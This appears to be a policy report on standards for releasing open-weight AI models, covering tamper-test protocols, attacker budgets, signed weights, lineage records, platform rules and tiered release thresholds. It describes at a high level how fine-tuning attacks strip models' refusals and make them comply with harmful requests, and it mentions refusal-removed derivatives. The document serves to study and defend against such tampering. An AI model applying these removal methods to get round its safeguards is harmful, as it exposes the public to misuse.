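Such guidance can gain influence if developers write parts of it into their own rules. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on systemic risk that refers to red-line categories from the general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will approve hosted access and open weights separately, so approval to host a model does not include approval to publish its weights. The company will compare each candidate model with the strongest model already available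 for download and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also describes restrictions on publishing the weights of DeepSeek's most capable models.

Separate approval matters because it makes someone at the company consider what changes when the weights leave its servers. But DeepSeek sets the conditions itself, can change them, and judges whether it has met them. Under a standard with an outside auditor, someone else would at least judge whether DeepSeek had met the conditions.

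### Which lost controls the documents replace

The table shows what each document offers in place of the controls that publishing a model's weights removes or weakens. It leaves out IEEE-USA's position statement, which is not a standard.

| Document | Covers open weights? | In place of vetting, rate limits and bans | In place of the developer's filters and monitoring | In place of updates and withdrawal |
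|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. AI Safety Institute, NIST AI 800-1 draft | Yes | Begin with hosted access or a limited audience | Ask platforms and other distributors to monitor | Plan for misuse when access cannot be reduced |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not specifically | Nothing specific | Each organisation monitors its own systems | Each organisation corrects its own systems |
| IEC 31010 | No | Methods for estimating the effect of the loss | The same | The same |
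| European standards under the 2023 request | Only as parts of high-risk systems | Nothing for private users | The product's maker keeps logs and monitors it | The product's maker corrects or withdraws it |
| TC260 framework, version 2.0 | Yes | Prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues | Logging and watermarking by the operator | Rollback and kill switches for the operator's own copy |
| TC260, version 3.0 | Yes | Clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and users | A warning that people can remove the safeguards | A warning that nobody can repair every copy |
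| Tse and colleagues | Yes, as its main subject | Checks by platforms and deployers; limited access in the yellow zone | Filters supplied with the weights; tracking of public derivatives | Postponement before release; action by other parties afterwards |

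## Where new standards could help and where they cannot

A standard can usefully require only what people already know how to do. If a committee standardizes a test method while researchers still disagree about it, developers may spend years meeting a bad requirement. The 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues describe for open-weight models help show which tasks are ready to be standardized. The last column of the table is an inference from the state of research they describe.

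| Area | Open problems | What a standard could specify now |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | How well filtering works for different harms; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; whether harmless data can still produce dangerous abilities | How developers report what they removed and by what method |
| Tamper-resistant training | More durable unlearning; changing a model's beliefs without side effects; stopping a model from using hazardous text that a search tool finds | Only how developers describe their method |
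| Tampering tests | Thorough test frameworks; which modifications to try; which attacks are redundant; how to test thousands of models | How testers run and report a named set of attacks |
| Staged deployment | Protecting the private part of a model split between user and server; making split models fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical | Names for the stages and the evidence needed at each |
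| Provenance | More durable watermarks; finding a model's ancestors at scale; proving how a developer trained a model | Signatures and declared ancestry |

Somebody also has to adopt the standard, and following it has to change something that matters.

### Tamper-test protocols

Testers could agree now on how to run and report a tamper test. *TamperBench* offers a candidate protocol. For each of its nine attacks, the tester tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most harmful result. The tester ignores any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test, because a compliant but incompetent model is less dangerous. Under these rules, each of the 21 models became far more compliant with harmful requests after at least one attack. Raising the limit from 10% to 20% made several models look even worse, so a standard would have to specify that limit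 too.

Research does not yet support a standard that certifies a model as tamper-proof. Casper and colleagues found that no framework covers all the known ways of changing a model, and that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning. Passing a test would show only that the model withstood the attacks included in it. Developers could also train models to resist a fixed list of attacks, so a standard would need regular revision and perhaps some attacks that testers keep secret.

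NIST is doing some of the groundwork for new standards. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI systems, with shared terms for an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a NIST draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, NIST's current term for advanced AI.) Even for ordinary benchmarks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

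Developers near the frontier, government testers and outside evaluators are the most likely users of a protocol for tampering tests. Few developers voluntarily report such tests. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded models released in 2025, each from a different organisation, and found a tampering test reported only for gpt-oss. A shared protocol would let outsiders compare the developers that do test. It could also fill a gap in the EU's Code of Practice, which requires robust safeguards without specifying an attack they must withstand.

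### A worked specification

This specification is invented. A standard sets a limit of 45 on a hazard test scored from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more dangerous ability. A model conforms if it scores below 45 after an attacker with a named budget has modified it. Testers get these results for one model:

| Attacker budget | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None; the model as shipped | 32 | Pass |
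| One person using one machine | 35 | Pass |
| A professional team with specialised data and many machines | 48 | Fail |

Whether the same model passes or fails depends on the tampering budget that the standard specifies. A standard that requires only testing "after tampering" would let the developer choose a budget at which the model passes.

The attacker's budget needs to specify computing power, working time, skill, training data, the number of attempts, and how much of the model's general ability the attacker may sacrifice. A dollar limit alone is not enough, because suitable training data may be harder to obtain than computing time. Two tests with the same dollar limit could give very different scores if the attacker receives the data in only one of them.

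The standard also has to say what happens when a result is close to the limit. Suppose the test has 300 questions and the score is the percentage answered correctly. An approximate 95% confidence interval is:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

A score of 48% has a range of about 42% to 54%, which includes the 45% limit. The model therefore fails if the developer has to show that its score is below 45%, but passes if a regulator has to show that it is above 45%. With 1,500 questions, the range narrows to about 45.5% to 50.5%, and the model fails under either rule.

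Engineers can measure each budget's score, but the scores do not show which attackers a society should guard against. Under the one-machine budget, hospitals, researchers and start-ups get the weights, but the public bears the risk from professional teams. The public avoids that risk under the professional budget, but those users lose the model. People who accept all three scores can still disagree about the release because they prioritize these groups differently. The choice of budget is therefore partly political, as is the limit of 45.

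A public authority that answers to both groups, such as a regulator acting under a law, should make that choice. It would need advice from security agencies on what attackers can do, and from testers on what each budget achieves. A committee of companies is badly placed to decide alone, because firms that publish weights gain from a small budget and rivals that sell hosted access gain from a large one.

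The authority should also publish its decision. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the US government has not done this for its voluntary review of frontier models. There may be good reasons to keep particular attacks secret, but the public needs to see the attacker budget in order to debate it.

A standards committee could leave the choice open by requiring developers to report all three rows. A company worried about careless staff might then use the second row, while a regulator used the third. That works for buyers, but somebody still has to pick a row for the release itself, because published weights reach every kind of attacker at once. The rows also need a date, because better tools may soon let one person do what took a professional team at the time of the test.

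### Release documentation

Documentation standards are closer to ready, because developers mostly have to write down what they already know. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out NIST's first public draft of such a standard. Its basic template for a model has eight fields but requires only enough information to identify the model. A more detailed default profile requires a licence entry if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, but leaves ancestry, cryptographic signatures, outside evaluations and results under adversarial conditions optional. A developer could therefore conform without disclosing which model it started from or how its own model behaved after tampering.

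The draft includes a way to fix this. Any interested party may write its own profile, which can make optional fields compulsory but cannot relax the basic template. A profile for open-weight releases could require:

- the models from which this one derives;
- a signature for the files;
- tamper-test scores, each with its attacker budget;
- the filters that an operator needs to add;
- an address for reporting flaws.

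The entry on filters matters because the draft defines a model as only its architecture and weights. That definition is sensible for open weights, since anyone can discard a separate filter. But a company building a product still needs to know which filters the developer relied on in its tests.

A hosting platform or a government buyer could adopt such a profile without waiting for an international standard. This would mainly make developers' omissions visible. Of the ten developers that Casper and colleagues reviewed, six mentioned removing or curating data for safety, some in a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance methods. Some may have used these methods without saying so, but outsiders currently cannot tell.

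Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that published evaluation results can help malicious users as well as legitimate ones. To limit this risk, a profile could require developers to publish scores and budgets but share working attack recipes only with vetted testers.

### Machine-readable licence terms

NIST's draft lets a developer fill in the licence field with text or a link. A lawyer can read either, but software cannot easily check whether a model's terms conflict with those of its parent model. A standard could define codes for the main terms, such as which uses the licence forbids and whether those bans pass to derivatives, and this would require agreement more than research.

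The codes would spread only if hosting platforms adopted them. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, requiring every uploader to declare a licence kept licence terms clear through many more generations of models. The standard should include a code for "unknown" so that uploaders do not guess just to complete a form.

Standard machine-readable codes for license terms would mainly help companies that want to comply. Their software could flag a model whose terms forbid the intended use before anyone built a product on it. A code can record a ban on military use, but it cannot make the ban enforceable in court or stop an army that ignores it.

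### Signed weights and lineage records

Model signing is the most mature of the candidates. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It works in four steps:

1. Software computes a hash for every file in the release.
2. It puts the hashes in one list.
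3. The developer signs the list with a private cryptographic key.
4. A user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

A valid signature shows who published a model's files and that nobody has altered them since, but not whether the model is safe. It protects people from impostors. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Maruseac describes how security researchers uploaded malicious "Llama" models to Hugging Face to show that users cannot trust a name.

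Platforms adopted the format before any formal standards body did. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's platform Kaggle also integrated the format. Maruseac hopes that software for running models will eventually block any model whose signature fails verification.

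A model's lineage is harder to establish. If someone fine-tunes a Qwen model and signs the result, the signature identifies that person but does not show that the model came from Qwen. OpenSSF plans to add claims such as "model B is a compressed version of model A" in version 2. As of July 2026, its members had not settled the format. One proposal put each claim on a separate line of a file, but then somebody could delete a claim they wanted to hide. An internet draft by Sharif goes further, with signed records of the training data, the full and compressed weights, and each answer the model gives. It is one individual's proposal, and no standards body has adopted it.

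Compressed copies show why these records need more detail. Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised versions, which store the weights at lower precision and often come from someone other than the developer. The developer's signature does not cover these files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) checked 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file and confirm that it matched the original weights.

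The missing information was mostly a record-keeping problem. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Once they supplied two settings that the model cards left out, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. One change to how the compression software was compiled also made its output identical across the machines they tested, while worsening the model's predictions by only 0.06%. A standard could require publishers to record these settings, which currently have no field in the file format that all 198 repositories use.

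Even complete records would trace only people who are willing to be traced, because someone who strips a model's refusals can sign the result under an invented name or leave it unsigned. Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, for example that the developer left out certain data, would be much stronger evidence, but Casper and colleagues describe the computation as prohibitive for large models.

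### Hosting-platform practice

A standard for hosting platforms could require them to check signatures at upload, ask uploaders to name the parent model, publish their removal rules, answer reports within a fixed time and warn other platforms about what they remove. Platforms would need staff and software to do this, but no new scientific research.

Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to identify models that violate platform rules. Tracing a model's ancestry from its weights alone would take millions of comparisons between models on a site like Hugging Face, and would still miss merged or disguised models. A realistic standard would therefore cover how platforms handle the violations they know about, and would not require them to find every forbidden model automatically.

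The platform, or a government, still has to decide what to forbid. Özcan and colleagues note that after gpt-oss was released, hundreds of versions appeared with the refusals removed. Some people want these models for crime and others for security research. Hugging Face itself needed a model that would not refuse its requests when it investigated the break-in it had suffered. A standard can set how quickly a platform must act on a complaint about such a model, but whether to host the model is a policy decision.

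Hugging Face and ModelScope have some reason to adopt common rules, because business customers want models they can trust. The rules would mostly affect casual users, since determined ones can get models elsewhere.

### Reporting flaws and incidents

People who find a flaw in an open-weight model need to tell others besides the developer, because thousands of derivatives may share it. A standard report form could include the hash of the model file, any changes the person made to it, the steps that reproduce the problem, and the likely harm. Developers, platforms and researchers could adopt such a form now.

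Lineage records would make these reports more useful. Maruseac describes GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps how software components depend on one another. If users mark a dataset as faulty, the tool can list the models trained on it. The same search could list the declared derivatives of a flawed base model, so a platform could warn the developers of those derivatives.

Researchers also need to know that they will not be sued for reporting what they find. Casper and colleagues found that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise legal protection for good-faith testing, and that some obstruct it with legal terms or technical barriers. A standard could include a ready-made promise of legal protection for developers to adopt.

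The timing of disclosure is harder to standardise. A researcher who finds a flaw in a hosted model can keep it private until the provider has fixed it, but some copies of an open-weight model will never receive the fix. A standard would therefore need to let researchers publish after a fixed period that gives cooperative operators time to update. NIST has issued key practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation, but misuse of downloaded copies involves many more parties.

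Better reporting would speed up fixes for people who adopt them and provide evidence for setting release thresholds, but it would not directly stop much misuse.

### Release thresholds and the tiered proposal

A threshold sets how dangerous a model may be before its developer should withhold the weights. In their report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues propose using thresholds to place models in tiers. To show why these are needed, they compare Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic treated as potentially dangerous for weapons development, with an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which was free to download and did better on general benchmarks. They admit that those benchmarks do not measure the danger that concerned Anthropic, but there was no common test for comparing the two models on that danger.

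The proposal amounts to roughly this:

| Situation | Access |
|---|---|
| Most models, which a credible standard would rate as low risk | Anyone can download the weights |
| A frontier model above the safety threshold, with clear scientific benefit | Only researchers with checked credentials can download the weights |
| Work that does not need the weights themselves | Users work with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment, without receiving the file |
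| A model too dangerous for any open tier | Most of the world has no access |

The second tier follows the example of medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which admit only approved researchers and hold them to security rules. An approved user can still leak the file, so sandboxes protect better. Casper and colleagues discuss technical alternatives, but none is ready. If the developer keeps part of a model on its own server, attackers may be able to reconstruct that part, and constant traffic between the two parts slows the model down. Hardware locks need specialised equipment. Computing on encrypted data is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

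A committee could define the tiers and the evidence for each today, but it could not yet defend particular numbers. Özcan and colleagues describe two expert reports on AI and biological weapons that agreed on the basic facts, including that current systems still needed a skilled human, but differed greatly in how urgently they treated the danger. One focused on specialised biological tools and the other on general language models. A single threshold for "biological risk" would hide this difference.

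They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods with specialists in each field, an approach modelled partly on the scientific board that advises the international chemical weapons organisation. They also suggest that the institutes work with security agencies that hold classified evidence, then publish guidance without the sensitive details. Developers could adopt the results voluntarily at first, and legislators could later make them binding.

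Thresholds would change the most of the candidate standards, because they apply before the weights are public and can stop a release. They are also the furthest from ready and the most political. Tiered access costs money because someone has to check credentials and run the sandboxes. A large company can pay for this, but a university group might find it easier not to publish.

### Recall, refusal and acceptable risk

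No standard can recall a copy of a model once someone has downloaded it. Most of these standards would apply before publication, or to companies that still distribute and run models. That helps with future releases and with ordinary users, but not with someone who already has the file and intends to misuse it.

A developer can also ignore a voluntary standard, but buyers and platforms can make that cost it sales. A government could buy only models that come with signatures and tamper-test results, and a cloud company could refuse to list models without them. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that a certification scheme may turn a standard's recommendations into requirements, so buyers need not wait for a stricter standard. But this pressure works only on developers who want customers, so it would not affect a group that releases its weights through BitTorrent and sells nothing.

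A standard also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, though it can show people what they disagree about, as the three rows of the invented example do. Buyers may mistake a certificate for proof of safety, so any certificate should state the attacker budget next to the result.

### Delay, large firms and small projects

Formal standards develop more slowly than AI. NIST set up its "zero drafts" project to speed up the process by writing a thorough draft before a standards committee begins work. It announced the project in March 2025, published its *Extended Outline* (2025) of a standard for AI documentation that September, and released the first full draft in July 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST will then submit a final version to a standards body as a proposal. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI may reject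 it, and if the committee accepts, the usual negotiations only begin then. Reaching the first full draft took 16 months, twice the eight-month lag that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Özcan and colleagues call the ISO process "sluggish" and would rely on AI safety institutes in the meantime. Model signing shows that interim specifications can work. OpenSSF released its first version in April 2025 and formalised the format in June, by which time NVIDIA was already signing models. Moving this quickly caused problems for some early adopters, because the first official release was not fully compatible with files they had signed in a test format. For tamper tests, a short-lived specification may even be better than a permanent one, since the attacks change so quickly.

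Large firms can dominate standards committees because they can pay experts to attend meetings for years. The four people who introduced the signing format worked for Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. NIST expects to be only one of many participants once its draft reaches ISO, so it could not protect smaller groups there.

Publishing drafts for public comment helps, within limits. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the American civil-liberties group asked NIST to add guidance on documenting whole AI systems. The July draft still covers only datasets and models, because NIST considers practice for whole systems less mature. That may be the right decision, but it shows that a right to comment is much weaker than a vote. Paying small organisations to take part and keeping decisions about acceptable risk with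 public authorities would both help more.

Compliance can also burden small projects. Under *TamperBench*'s settings, nine attacks with 40 trials each require 360 runs per model, which a student fine-tuning a small model cannot afford as easily as a company that spent millions on training. Amironesei and Dunietz advise organisations to scale their documentation to their size. Tests for dangerous capabilities should instead depend on what the model can do. A student whose model is far below the frontier could then run a short check that the refusals still work, and cite the original developer's tests for the rest.

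Platforms can automate some of the work. Kaggle's upload software runs the signing tool itself, so a hobbyist who publishes a model there gets a signature without learning how signing works.
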